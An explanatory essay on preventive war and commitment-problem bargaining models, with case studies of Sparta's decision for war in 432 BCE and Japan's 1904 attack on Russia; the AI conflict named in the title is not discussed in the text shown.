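# Historical preventive wars and strikes against rising rivals, and what they suggest about conflict over advanced AI

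## What is a preventive war, and why would a state choose one?

A preventive war is one that a state starts mainly to stop a rival from becoming stronger, on the reasoning that it is better to fight now than later. Historians have traced this reasoning in decisions for war across nearly three millennia, according to *Preventive War* (Levy, 2011), a political scientist's short guide to the concept. Its critics have included Otto von Bismarck, the nineteenth-century German chancellor, who likened preventive war to suicide for fear of death.

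The declining state is the side that expects to lose relative power, and the rising state is the side that expects to gain it, regardless of which is stronger today. A country can grow richer and better armed every year and still be the declining state if its rival grows faster. A power shift is a change in the two states' relative strength. Some power shifts take decades, but threshold shifts happen suddenly, when a rival finishes a railway, receives foreign weapons or builds a nuclear bomb. Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 is a common example of a preventive war, because Japanese leaders feared how much force Russia could send to East Asia once it completed the Trans-Siberian Railway.

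A preventive strike has the same aim as a preventive war but is a limited attack, usually on one facility or weapons programme, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The fighting may still escalate, since the target can retaliate.

A preemptive attack differs from a preventive one in that the attacker believes the other side is about to attack within days or weeks, although politicians often use the two words interchangeably. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt and Syria in June 1967. In *Striking First*, Betts (2003) calls the evidence of a coming Arab attack about as good as such evidence ever gets, because Egypt had closed the Strait of Tiran and Arab leaders were talking openly of war. Israel also could not easily wait, because it had to call up its reserves to match the Arab armies and could not keep so many workers in uniform for long without risking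 economic collapse.

Preemptive wars are very rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter counted only three since 1815: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the war of 1967. Betts attributes this rarity to the ambiguity of military preparations, since a government that sees its rival mobilise can seldom tell whether the rival plans to attack or fears being attacked. He thinks China misjudged even in Korea, because American forces would almost certainly have stopped at the Korean border. In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006), Lindley classed between 19 and 33 percent of 79 wars as preemptive or preventive, but he used looser criteria that included almost any attack on a state that wanted to change the status quo.

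### A motive for war

Levy advises against treating preventive war as a type of war, because the label defines a war by one supposed cause and most wars have several. It is also unclear how strong the wish to forestall a rival must be for a war to qualify. If that wish had to be sufficient to cause the war by itself, the category would be empty, since Levy knows of no war that fits. If it only had to be necessary, the label would still mislead whenever other conditions were necessary too. He therefore prefers to speak of prevention as a motive or a strategy, and to ask how much it contributed to a war. *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) had already taken this approach, arguing that a power shift gives leaders a reason to fight, but that whether they act on it depends on many other factors.

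Levy also defines prevention narrowly, as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. Jonathan Renshon, in a 2006 book, counts any action to forestall a grave threat to national security, and so includes wars over a loss of status or prestige. The historian Paul Schroeder includes wars to rescue an international order that seems about to break down, even where the attacker does not particularly want to weaken its enemy. Levy objects that these definitions group together too many different things, and he seems right if the aim is to explain wars. Almost every government that starts a war can point to some future harm it hoped to avoid, so a definition that includes all such harms no longer separates fear of a rival's growth from ambition, honour or alliance duty. The narrow definition does leave out some fears that leaders really had, but those fears belong among the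 rival explanations of a war.

A state can have a preventive motive for war without attacking first. A state that attacks preemptively would often prefer peace but thinks it no longer has that choice, whereas a state with a preventive motive wants war soon to avoid a worse one later. Its leaders may try to provoke the rival into attacking first, so that other countries blame the rival and the public at home rallies to a war of defence.

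### Why costly wars are a puzzle

A state that expects to weaken may choose to fight while it is still strong. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that fear of decline alone does not explain this choice.

Fearon starts from the fact that war destroys things. Suppose that two states are dividing $100, and that either can start a war in which each side loses $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20). Any split that gives each side more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31, is better for both than fighting. The same holds when one side is much stronger. If state A wins with probability p, and the two sides lose cA and cB by fighting, measured as shares of the prize, then both prefer any division that gives A more than p − cA and less than p + cB. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.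 It exists as long as war is destructive, the prize is divisible and leaders do not seek risk for its own sake.

So to explain a war between rational states, we have to explain why they did not reach a settlement that both would have preferred. Fearon finds two good explanations. Leaders may know things about their own strength or resolve that the other side does not, and have reason to bluff about them. Or they may see a good settlement but be unable to trust each other to keep it. He puts preventive war under the second explanation, known as the commitment problem. The rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, and would gladly offer concessions now and in the future to avoid that. But it cannot bind itself to the future concessions, because no court or police force can make states keep their promises, and once it is strong it will have good reason to ask for more.

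### A worked example

A simple two-period model shows when the problem leads to war. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each period. The declining state wins a war with probability p1 if it fights now and a lower probability, p2, if it fights later. War imposes a one-time cost of cD on the declining state and cR on the rising state. The winner of a war now takes the whole prize in both periods.

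Fighting now is therefore worth 2p1 − cD to the declining state, or 1.5 if p1 is 0.8 and the cost cD is 0.1.

In the best peace the declining state could hope for, the rising state gives up everything in the first period, which is worth at most 1. In the second period the rising state is stronger, and it will refuse any share smaller than what it could win by fighting, which is (1 − p2) − cR. If the declining state makes the final offer in that period, it can offer exactly this minimum and keep the rest, p2 + cR. If p2 is 0.3 and the cost is again 0.1, the rest is 0.4, and peace is worth 1.4 in all. War is worth 1.5, so the declining state fights.

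In general it fights when 2p1 − cD is greater than 1 + p2 + cR, or, after rearranging, when

p1 − p2 > (1 − p1) + cD + cR.

The left side is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning. The right side is what can offset that fall if the two states stay at peace: the most the rising state can give today beyond what its rival would expect from fighting, and the costs of war that both sides avoid. Changing one number at a time shows the effect of each.

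| p1 | p2 | Cost to each side | Value of war now | Value of best peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | War |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Peace |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Peace |

The declining state in the second row loses a good deal of strength but is still better off taking the concessions than attacking, so decline alone does not produce war. With costs of 0.1 each, its chance of winning must fall by more than 0.4 before it attacks. Doubling the costs raises that figure to 0.6. A state that is already weak has even less reason to attack. With costs of 0.1 each, a declining state whose chance of winning today is 0.6 or lower never fights in this model, even if it expects to have no chance later. This fits Levy's observation that weaker states rarely choose preventive war against stronger ones, with Japan in 1941 as the important exception.

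Both states would do better under a treaty than in the war in the first row. The war leaves the declining state with an expected 1.5 and the rising state with 0.3, and destroys 0.2. A treaty that gave the declining state the whole prize today and 0.6 of it tomorrow would leave them with 1.6 and 0.4. But tomorrow the rising state could get 0.6 by threatening to fight, so it would not accept 0.4, and both sides know this today. The declining state can secure 1.5 by fighting now and the rising state can secure 0.6 by waiting. Together these come to 2.1, but there is only 2 to divide.

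Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalized this. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size, because the rising state may be able to compensate its rival for a series of small losses but not for the same total loss all at once. Powell found the same mechanism in preemptive attacks. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power against the state that waited.

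How much the losses from war deter a state depends on details of the model. The example above favors peace by letting the declining state make the final offer. Fearon lets the rising state make the demands. That changes the outcome in the second row of the table to war, because the declining state then keeps only 0.4 in the second period, making peace worth 1.4 against 1.5 for fighting. His model also has an endless series of periods, so for patient states the one-time loss from war is almost nothing compared with the benefits at stake. Powell assumes that war destroys a fixed fraction of all future benefits, so the loss stays large. If that fraction is a fifth, a patient declining state fights only when it expects its chance of winning to drop by more than 25 percentage points. The exact thresholds therefore shouldn't carry much weight, but in every version a larger shift in power makes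 war more likely, and a large enough loss, if it lasts, makes war less likely.

In Fearon's account, a declining state can choose preventive war even if no later war would come, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown. By contrast, the US Department of Defense definitions that Lindley quotes tie preventive war to the belief that a later conflict is inevitable. Fearon uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example. Even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great leverage over a country that depended on oil. The two sides can also go to war without misjudging or disagreeing about each other's strength or intentions.

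In theory, a rising state could avoid a preventive war by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensation this way. Under that practice, a power that gained territory was expected to let the others gain some too.

### What the model leaves out, and a test for the cases

Real leaders do not know p1 or p2, so they guess how far their state will decline, what the rival will want once it is strong, and how a war would end. Levy points out that both choices are gambles, since a state that waits may find that its decline stops or that its rival has become friendly. Betts gives this uncertainty more weight and regards preventive war as almost always a bad choice, because the harm from starting a war is certain and the later attack is not. However, psychologists have found that people facing losses tend to take larger risks, which could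 make leaders of a declining state more willing to fight than the arithmetic would predict.

Allies can make a preventive war more or less likely. A declining state that finds a strong ally may no longer need to fight, but one that expects its rival to gain allies later has more reason to fight soon. A declining state can also build up its arms or try to revive its economy, and a slow power shift leaves more time for these efforts and for finding allies. Levy suspected in 1987 that great powers hesitate to rely on alliances for long-term security, though he offered this only as a working hypothesis.

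Domestic politics also affects the choice, because a state does not decide as one person would. Leaders must answer at once for a war they start but can leave the consequences of waiting to a successor, which favours waiting. Economic decline can favour war instead, because it can weaken a government at home while weakening the country abroad, and both problems may tempt leaders to fight. In such cases it is hard to tell whether leaders acted more from fear for their own position or for the country's.

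The example also assumes that the power shift simply happens, whereas a rising state often chooses whether to arm. It further assumes that a war settles the outcome in both periods, but a bombed reactor may be back in operation within a few years. If the rival can rebuild that quickly, an attack gains the attacker much less than the model implies.

Because many other factors can also lead to war, a power shift followed by a war is weak evidence of a preventive motive. Three questions give a better test.

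The first is whether leaders expected decline. What counts is their own forecast at the time, even if it was wrong.

The second is whether they said so in private. Public statements are poor evidence because, as Betts notes, attackers always describe their wars as preventive or preemptive. Levy likewise warned that a government bent on conquest may use a rival's growth as an excuse. Minutes, diaries and letters are more trustworthy, although even in private officials use arguments they think will persuade their colleagues.

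The third question is whether they would have fought without the fear of decline. No document can settle this outright, but it helps to know whether they had planned the attack before the rival began to grow, and whether they had other aims that only a war could achieve. If they would have fought anyway, fear of decline explains at most the timing of the war.

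## Did Sparta go to war because it feared the growth of Athens?

Athens and Sparta were allies against Persia in 480 BCE, but they fought each other in the Peloponnesian War from 431 until Athens surrendered in 404. In the half-century before the war, Athens had turned a league of Greek cities into an empire. Thucydides writes in *History of the Peloponnesian War* that most of these cities preferred to pay Athens rather than supply ships, so their money built up the Athenian navy while they lost the means to revolt. Sparta led its own alliance, the Peloponnesian League, whose main strength was infantry. The two blocs fought on and off until 446/5, when they agreed to a thirty-year peace and Athens gave up its footholds in the Peloponnese. In the fourteenth year of that peace, the Spartans voted that Athens had broken it.

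Most of the public complaints against Athens involved Corinth, Sparta's most important ally. Athens had allied with Corcyra, a neutral island with a large navy, and had fought Corinthian ships to defend it. Athens was also besieging Potidaea, a Corinthian colony that paid it tribute and had revolted. Corinthian volunteers were inside the city. Megara, another Spartan ally, complained that Athens had shut it out of the Athenian market and the ports of the empire.

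Thucydides, an Athenian who lived through the war, thought the "truest explanation" was the growth of Athens, which "brought fear to the Lacedaemonians [Spartans] and forced them to war" (C. F. Smith's translation). After describing the Spartan vote, he writes that fear of Athenian power moved the Spartans more than their allies' arguments did. He makes the point a third time after his history of the preceding fifty years.

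Scholars dispute what Thucydides meant by "forced". In Richard Crawley's translation, the growth of Athens and the alarm it caused "made war inevitable", which sounds almost like a law about rising powers. Thucydides did not specify whom the fear forced. Noonan (1992), in *Thucydides 1.23.6*, takes him to mean the Greeks generally. The historian Geoffrey de Ste. Croix took him to mean the Spartans, and argued that people under this kind of compulsion still have a good deal of choice. Low (2024), in *The Origins of the Peloponnesian War, the Origins of the Peloponnesian War*, agrees that the compulsion was partly a matter of perception, but objects that de Ste. Croix makes it almost a free choice and neglects the Athenian growth that gave the Spartans reason to feel they had no alternative. On her reading, Thucydides describes something close to a preventive motive and does not claim that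 war was inevitable.

Heath (1986) points out in *Thucydides 1.23.5-6* that Thucydides also offers the public complaints as reasons why the peace broke down, rather than as mere pretexts, and that calling one explanation the "truest" implies that others are true as well. Heath thinks fear made the Spartans quick to see Athenian actions as crimes, but that they would hardly have fought if they had not persuaded themselves that Athens had broken the treaty.

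### The debate of 432

Thucydides is almost the only source for what the Spartans said, and he composed the speeches himself. He gave speakers what he thought the occasion called for, while keeping to the general sense of what they had said. The Spartans also sent all outsiders away before they deliberated. His account of that session is therefore much weaker evidence of private views than the minutes of a modern cabinet.

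In the open session beforehand, the Corinthians made a plainly preventive argument. As Thucydides reports it, they blamed Sparta for letting Athens fortify itself after the Persian invasion and then build long walls to the sea. They complained that the Spartans alone waited for an enemy to double in size instead of "crushing it in its infancy". But they asked Sparta to relieve an ally, Potidaea, by invading Attica, the territory around Athens, as it had promised. They warned that if Sparta refused, it would drive its friends to "some other alliance".

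Some Athenian envoys, who were in Sparta on other business, replied by reminding the Spartans how strong Athens was, hoping this would make them prefer peace. They also explained that Athens could not safely give up its empire, the source of the strength that Sparta feared, because its subjects hated Athens and any that left would join Sparta. But they offered to submit the complaints to arbitration, as the peace treaty provided.

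When the Spartans met alone, most speakers wanted war at once because they considered Athens the aggressor. King Archidamus, who had fought in many wars, urged them to wait. Sparta could not match the Athenian fleet and had no money in its treasury to build ships. Its army could devastate Attica, but the Athenians could import what they needed by sea, and he feared the war would last into the next generation. He advised the Spartans to send envoys to Athens, look for allies with ships or money, whether Greek or not, and build up their own resources. In two or three years, he argued, Sparta would be much stronger and could attack then if Athens had not given way. Until then, Sparta should leave Athenian farmland undamaged, because the threat of destroying it would give Athens a reason to yield.

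Archidamus took Athenian power at least as seriously as the war party did, but he expected Sparta's position to improve with time, which is the reverse of the preventive argument.

Sthenelaidas, one of that year's ephors (Sparta's leading magistrates), answered him in a short speech. He said that others had money, ships and horses, but Sparta had good allies and must not hand them over to Athens. He appealed to Spartan honour and rejected lawsuits and long deliberation. He waited until his last sentence to urge the Spartans not to let Athens grow greater.

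De Ste. Croix read that clause as a return to Thucydides' truest cause. Heath reads it as an argument about timing, in which the wrongs done to the allies already justified war and waiting would help Athens more than Sparta. Heath's reading fits the speech better, because Sthenelaidas was answering a king who had just claimed that waiting would help Sparta more. On this reading, the ephor had already decided on other grounds that Sparta should fight, and he used the preventive argument to decide when.

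Sthenelaidas asked the Spartans to vote on whether Athens was guilty of breaking the treaty, a question that did not mention Athenian power. The Spartans normally voted by shouting, but he claimed that he could not tell which shout was louder and made the two sides stand apart. Thucydides says he did this to make them show their opinions openly and so increase their enthusiasm for war. A clear majority stood with those who thought Athens was guilty.

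Sparta then called its allies together for a vote of their own. The Corinthians had already canvassed them city by city, afraid that help would come too late for Potidaea. At this second meeting the Corinthians spoke confidently about a long war. They argued that the Peloponnesians could borrow from the temple treasuries at Olympia and Delphi to hire away Athens' foreign sailors, and that if Athens held out, the Peloponnesians would have more time to match its skill at sea. Their confidence is hard to reconcile with the view that time favoured Athens, although they wanted a war and so had reason to make it sound winnable.

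### Earlier chances to fight

Sparta had let several earlier opportunities to attack Athens pass. Its leaders had been uneasy about Athens since just after the Persian invasion, when they asked the Athenians not to rebuild their city walls. In the 460s they secretly promised to invade Attica to help the island of Thasos, which was in revolt against Athens, but an earthquake and a rebellion of the helots, the enslaved people who farmed Sparta's land, stopped them. Later, while a large Athenian force was fighting in Egypt, the Persian king sent an envoy with money to persuade the Spartans to invade Attica, but the envoy failed. A Spartan-led army entered Attica in 446, when Athens faced revolts in Euboea and Megara, but it soon turned back and the peace followed.

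The revolt of Samos in 440 was perhaps Sparta's best chance of all to attack Athens. The Samians had a fleet, Byzantium revolted with them, and for fourteen days they controlled the waters around their island. Athens needed a nine-month siege to defeat them. The Peloponnesian allies split evenly over whether to help the rebels, and Corinth argued against it on the principle that every power may punish its own allies. Thucydides reports this debate in a speech by Corinthians who wanted a favour from Athens in return, so they may have exaggerated their part.

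In 432 the Spartans voted first and consulted their allies afterwards. If they followed the same order in 440, they were probably already inclined to fight over Samos, and their allies held them back. Corinth's change of position would then matter more than any change in Spartan feeling.

Thucydides writes that Sparta took so long to act because the Spartans were slow to go to war unless they had to, and because wars at home hampered them. They moved only when Athenian power had become impossible to ignore and "their own confederacy became the object of its encroachments". So although Thucydides thought fear was the truest cause of the war, he did not think the growth of Athens alone had been enough to start it.

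A more radical objection is that there was little recent growth to fear. Kagan (1989), in *The Outbreak of the Peloponnesian War*, first published in 1969, rejects the view that the war was inevitable. *Revisiting Thucydides' Explanation of the Peloponnesian War* (The Strategy Bridge, 2016) notes his view that Athenian power did not grow between 445 and 435 BC. Any increase came afterwards, when a civil war in Epidamnus drew in Corinth and Corcyra. If Kagan is right, Athens had not been rising steadily before the Spartans voted for war, but had already made one sudden gain, an alliance that brought it the support of Corcyra's navy. The Spartans could still have expected further gains, and a preventive motive depends on what leaders expect. But Thucydides also writes that they saw most of Greece already subject to Athens, which suggests that they feared the existing size of the empire as well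 as its future growth.

The Athenians repeated their offer of arbitration in their final answer to Sparta, but the Spartans did not accept it. Thucydides reports that years later the Spartans came to think they had been at fault, because they had refused arbitration and because their Theban allies had entered Plataea in peacetime. Sparta's refusal is some evidence that more was at stake than the complaints, since an arbitrator could have ruled on Potidaea or Megara but would have left Athens as strong as before. A simpler explanation is that arbitration would have taken time and Potidaea was under siege.

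In a 1972 book on the origins of the war, de Ste. Croix held Sparta responsible for it and traced Sparta's fear of Athens to the helots. As Low summarizes his case, Sparta had to keep outside enemies away because an attack might encourage the helots to revolt, which was a constant danger. Sparta therefore feared Athenian power more than another state would have, and it had created this weakness itself by enslaving the helots. Events during an earlier helot rebellion support his argument. Sparta asked Athens for troops to help besiege the rebels, then sent the Athenians home for fear that they would side with the rebels. Athens later gave the defeated rebels a new home at Naupactus.

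The Strategy Bridge concludes instead that Sparta worried more about a revolt by its slaves, the helots, than about the growth of Athens. The two fears are hard to separate, because a stronger Athens could do more to help a revolt. The danger from the helots was permanent, so it can explain why the Spartans feared Athens so much but not why they chose war in 432.

### The fear of losing Corinth

The political scientist Graham Allison coined the term "Thucydides Trap" for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, a pattern he looked for in sixteen later cases. Bayliss, a historian of Sparta, argues in *Does Xi Jinping Really Think China is Athens and the US is Sparta?* that Athens and Sparta fit the idea badly. He regards Athens as already the dominant power in the mid-fifth century, and thinks the Spartans in Thucydides' narrative fear the break-up of their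 alliance more than they fear Athens. Platias and Trigkas (2021), in *Unravelling the Thucydides’ Trap*, challenge the related idea that the two sides escalated into war inadvertently. The Spartans had debated the decision, voted on it, and consulted both their allies and the oracle at Delphi.

Bayliss's first point does not rule out a preventive motive, since a declining state can already be the weaker one. His second point is a stronger objection, but Sparta's fear of losing allies was partly a fear of Athens. If Corinth had left the league, Sparta would have lost a major naval ally and perhaps other members too, and its position against Athens would have worsened at once. Sparta could hope to prevent this threshold shift by fighting on Corinth's behalf.

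It is less clear that the Spartans believed Corinth would leave the alliance. The Corinthians named no other ally and admitted that they would never find one that suited them as well as Sparta. They could hardly have turned to Athens, which they hated. Neither Archidamus nor Sthenelaidas mentions the threat in the speeches Thucydides gives them. Sthenelaidas talks about the shame of betraying allies, and the majority may have been thinking more about honour than the balance of power.

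Fear of Athens was still probably necessary for the war. Without it, the Spartans would have had much less reason to refuse arbitration over quarrels that were mainly Corinth's, and less reason to think Corinth's loyalty was worth a major war. But they had already been afraid enough to promise an invasion some thirty years earlier, so fear does not explain the timing. Corinth's change of position does more to explain it. Corinth had opposed a war with Athens in 440, but by 432 it had fought Athens over Corcyra, had men under siege in Potidaea and was demanding that Sparta keep its promise to help the city.

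Many Spartans also seem to have expected a short war. Archidamus warned them not to hope that devastating Attica would end it quickly, which suggests that some of them did. People who expect an easy victory need less fear of the future to choose war. The war in fact lasted twenty-seven years, and Sparta won only after building a fleet with Persian money.

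## Why did Japan attack Russia in 1904, before the Trans-Siberian Railway was finished?

On the night of 8 February 1904, Japanese destroyers attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, a naval base in Manchuria, north-eastern China. The two governments had been negotiating over Manchuria and neighbouring Korea for the previous six months. Russia's army of more than a million soldiers was far larger than Japan's, but most of it was in Europe. Japanese leaders expected Russia to become much better able to fight in East Asia.

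The rivalry went back to 1895, when Japan defeated China and took the Liaodong Peninsula, where Port Arthur stands. Russia, Germany and France made Japan give the peninsula back, and three years later Russia leased it. In 1900 Russia occupied Manchuria during the Boxer Rebellion, an uprising against foreigners in China. Russia had to gradually pull back from Korea at that time because it was struggling to protect its railway lines in Manchuria (Nish, 1966). In 1902 Russia promised China that it would withdraw its troops in stages, but it stopped after the first stage. It was also moving more troops towards the Yalu River, Korea's northern border, according to *Japan's Strategic Decision to Attack the Russian Fleet in Manchuria, 1904* (Kottom, 2025).

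### What Japan expected Russia to gain

Russia had been building the Trans-Siberian Railway since 1891. By early 1904 trains could run from Moscow to Port Arthur except for a gap of about 160 miles around the southern end of Lake Baikal. Ferries carried men and supplies across the lake, but thick ice delayed them in winter. Only about 100,000 Russian troops were east of the lake, and they were scattered over a vast area, while Japan's thirteen divisions were a few days' sailing from Korea. A continuous line would let Russia bring in enough men to outnumber the Japanese.

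Russia closed the gap in the railway in September 1904, seven months into the war. The line still had only a single track, and Steinberg writes in *The Russo-Japanese War and World History* that Russia needed until May 1905 to reinforce its armies in Manchuria. By then it had many more men there than Japan. Japanese leaders were therefore right to fear the railway, although it changed the balance of forces more gradually than the term "threshold shift" implies.

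Japan had a small naval lead that it could not expect to keep. It had six modern battleships to Russia's seven in the Pacific, but six large armoured cruisers to Russia's four. Three of those four were at Vladivostok, more than 600 miles from the main squadron at Port Arthur. Russia was finishing five more battleships in the Baltic, and another was already on its way east. Kottom writes that Japanese planners did not expect the Baltic fleet to arrive before October 1904. Once that fleet arrived, Japan could lose control of the sea, which it needed to supply an army in Korea or Manchuria.

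Port Arthur was also becoming harder to capture. Japan had taken it from China in a single day in 1894. Russian engineers planned to keep fortifying it until 1909, and in early 1904 the landward defences were far from complete. Even so, the fortress held out until January 1905, and Japan lost nearly 60,000 killed and wounded in the siege. A finished fortress would have given the enlarged Russian fleet a safe base close to Japan's supply routes.

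Japan's diplomatic position was also favourable, but perhaps not for long. Under a five-year alliance signed in 1902, Britain had promised to fight beside Japan if a second power joined Russia, which made France unlikely to help its Russian ally.

### Six months of negotiation

Japan proposed talks in July 1903. The Japanese Government's *Correspondence Regarding the Negotiations Between Japan and Russia* (1904) includes the instructions that Foreign Minister Komura Jutarō sent to Kurino Shin'ichirō, Japan's minister in St Petersburg. Komura wrote that Japan had held back while it hoped Russia would keep its promise to leave Manchuria, but that Russia was now tightening its hold. He called Korea "an important outpost in Japan's line of defence" and thought a Russian presence on Korea's flank would be a constant menace. The government gave these telegrams to parliament a month after going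 to war, so it had good reason to choose ones that made Japan look patient.

Kurino handed over Japan's terms on 12 August. Both countries would respect the independence and territory of China and Korea. Russia would recognise Japan's predominant interests in Korea, including an exclusive right to give the Korean government advice and military assistance. In return, Japan would recognise Russia's special interests in the Manchurian railways. The terms heavily favoured Japan, which would have gained something close to a protectorate over Korea, while Russia would have gained only railway rights in a region its army already occupied.

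The Russian foreign minister, Count Lamsdorff, received the proposals politely but did little with them, explaining that the tsar had been away at military manoeuvres. He then asked to move the talks to Tokyo, so that the Russian minister there could consult Admiral Alexeyev, the tsar's viceroy in the Far East. Kurino objected that these were questions of high policy, and he doubted that Alexeyev wanted a compromise. Lamsdorff said that he would soon be travelling abroad with the tsar, and admitted that "the Russian way of conducting business here is not very expeditious". On 9 September, four weeks after presenting its terms, Japan gave way and agreed to move the talks. It still did not know whether Russia accepted the terms even as a basis for discussion.

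Russia's first counter-proposals, on 3 October, required Japan to treat Manchuria as outside its sphere of interest and made no promise to respect Chinese territory. Russia would accept Japan's predominance in Korea, but Japan could not use any Korean territory for strategic purposes, and neither country could send troops north of the 39th parallel, which would have closed more than a third of Korea to the Japanese army. On 30 October Japan proposed a narrower neutral zone, 50 kilometres deep on each side of the border. It also offered to treat Manchuria as outside its special interests if Russia did the same for Korea. Russia answered six weeks later, leaving out Manchuria and repeating its conditions on Korea.

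In January Russia offered to respect the treaty rights of other powers in Manchuria, but only if Japan accepted the restrictions in Korea. Japan sent its last terms on 13 January and pressed for a reply. A Russian answer that softened some of the conditions reached the Russian minister in Tokyo on 7 February, after Japan had broken off relations.

Historians disagree about how close the two sides were to a settlement. Kato (2007), in *What Caused the Russo-Japanese War*, reviews research by Chiba Isao showing that Prime Minister Katsura, Komura and the elder statesmen who advised the emperor kept hoping for an agreement until the end of 1903. Kato also cites Hirono Yoshihiko, who argues that Russia gradually scaled back its claims in Korea, and that Japan regarded these concessions as serious compromises. But the two governments had different understandings of how much Russia's rights in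 Korea mattered, so Hirono doesn't find it surprising that diplomacy failed.

### An even chance, if Japan attacked at once

Japan decided to attack at an imperial council on 4 February 1904. The army's chief of staff said Japan had a fifty-fifty chance of winning "if their attack began immediately", in Fearon's paraphrase. On 5 February, Komura instructed Kurino by telegram to deliver the note severing diplomatic relations, and Japan attacked Port Arthur three days later.

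Fearon used the case to illustrate private information, the first of his two explanations for why rational states fight. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100 percent. Japan knew more because it had an excellent intelligence service in Manchuria and because only its own leaders could judge how much a decade of reform had improved its army. Japan could not correct the Russian view by talking, because Russia would have dismissed any boast as a bluff, and a convincing explanation of how Japan meant to win would have revealed its plan of attack. Russia therefore refused concessions that it might have made if it had known Japan's real strength.

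Japan's chief of staff gave his country even odds only "if their attack began immediately", a condition that Philip Streich and Levy (2016), in *Information, Commitment, and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905*, take as evidence of a preventive motive. The condition set a deadline on the talks, and every Russian delay used up some of the time left. Japan's declining prospects also created a commitment problem, since Russia could promise to stay out of Korea but would find the promise easier to break once it had its railway and its ships. Russia's failure to leave Manchuria gave Japan little reason to trust it.

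The word "immediately" could also refer to the advantage of surprise, which would have mattered even if Russia had not been growing stronger. The navy asked the council for a two-week delay to improve its odds. Two armoured cruisers that Japan had bought from Argentina were still at sea, and they reached Japan on 16 February. So Japan's position at sea was about to improve slightly before it got worse, and the army's haste cannot have come from a fear of what Russia would gain within days. Other evidence does point to a longer-term fear. Kottom reports that Japanese ministers made an almost purely preventive argument among themselves. They agreed that if they put off the war, Japan "may lose even [its] national existence", and that they should act while the balance of strength favoured them.

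Neither explanation works well alone. The two-period model described earlier suggests that a state with only an even chance of winning should accept a good offer rather than fight, even if it expects to decline. Suppose that Japan's chance of winning was 0.5 in 1904 and would later fall to 0.2, and that each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. Fighting at once was worth 0.9 to Japan. Russia could have matched that by giving Japan 0.6 of the prize immediately, because Japan could still expect 0.3 later. Russia would also have done better than by fighting. But if Russia had offered only 0.4 because it thought Japan would never dare to attack, peace would have been worth 0.7 to Japan, and Japan would have chosen war.

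Suppose instead that Japan's chance was going to stay at 0.5 and that Russia would come to recognise this. Japan could then expect 0.6 later, so even the poor first offer would give it 1.0 in total, and it would do better to keep negotiating. The figures are invented, but they show how the two causes could have worked together. Russia's misjudgment kept its offers low, and its growing strength made it too risky for Japan to wait for better ones.

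### Why Russian leaders did not expect an attack

Fearon treats Russia's error as reasonable given what Russian leaders could know, and it was partly reasonable. The Japanese army kept its methods secret, and most European observers also expected Russia to win. The main exception was the British, who had learned more about Japan's forces through their alliance with Japan.

However, Tsar Nicholas II also ignored information that he did have. Kottom writes that War Minister Kuropatkin, army intelligence officers and the tsar's brother-in-law all warned him about Japan's growing capabilities, but that he remained convinced that the Japanese were racially inferior. Fearon's theory excludes such errors, because he counts a disagreement about relative strength as rational only if it comes from private information, and treats emotional bias as a different explanation. To the extent that prejudice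 caused the Russian error, the war is a weaker example of his mechanism, because Japan could have revealed more about its army and still not been believed.

Divisions within the Russian government made the problem worse. A group around Alexander Bezobrazov, a retired officer with a timber venture on the Yalu, won the tsar's support in 1903. According to research by Igor Lukoianov that Kato describes, this group wanted to push into Korea, where Japan was least willing to compromise, by developing the Yalu region. Lamsdorff was conducting talks on a policy he did not control. Japan could not tell whether a slow reply meant disagreement in St Petersburg or an attempt to gain time until the railway was ready. Because its own advantage was shrinking, it had good reason to assume that Russia was stalling.

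### Would the two empires have fought anyway?

Steinberg gives the power shift little weight as a cause. He describes the war as a product of its time, in which two states with imperial ambitions wanted the same territory. Russia had been expanding eastward for centuries, and after the humiliation of 1895 Japanese leaders were determined to have their own empire. Kato notes that the explanation for the attack depends partly on what the war was about. Historians who think it was about Korea tend to see Japan as defending itself, while those who think it was about Manchuria tend to see a war of conquest. Kato thinks the Korean and Manchurian questions had become entangled in ways the leaders themselves did not clearly understand.

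Imperial ambition explains why Japan and Russia had something to fight over, and why Japan defined its security to include control of Korea. It explains the timing less well, because the same ambitions had existed since the 1890s and the two governments had managed them with a series of agreements on Korea. Ito Yukio, another historian in Kato's survey, thinks war might have been avoidable even in 1903 if Ito Hirobumi, an elder statesman who favoured conciliation, had not given up the leadership of the largest party in parliament that July.

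Japan would probably not have attacked in February 1904 if its leaders had not feared decline. They had sought a deal for months and thought they were as likely to lose a war as to win it, so they would have had strong reasons to wait if waiting had seemed safe. They might still have fought later, since Russia showed no sign of leaving Manchuria and Japan did not intend to give up Korea.

### The outcome

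Japanese leaders knew they could not sustain a long war, and they counted on a neutral power to mediate before their resources ran out. The naval writer Julian Corbett later took the war as a model of how an island power can defeat a much larger enemy by fighting for limited aims, as Sprance notes in *The Russo-Japanese War*. Japan drove the Russians out of Korea in the spring of 1904. In May 1905 it destroyed the fleet that had sailed from the Baltic, losing three torpedo boats, with 700 men killed or wounded, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Russo-Japanese War* (2021).

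Japan had almost reached its limit on land by then. Steinberg writes that after the Battle of Mukden, in early 1905, Japan's foreign bankers concluded that it had run out of men, and they stopped lending. Russia's numerical advantage was growing, but revolution at home and the loss of the fleet persuaded the tsar to negotiate.

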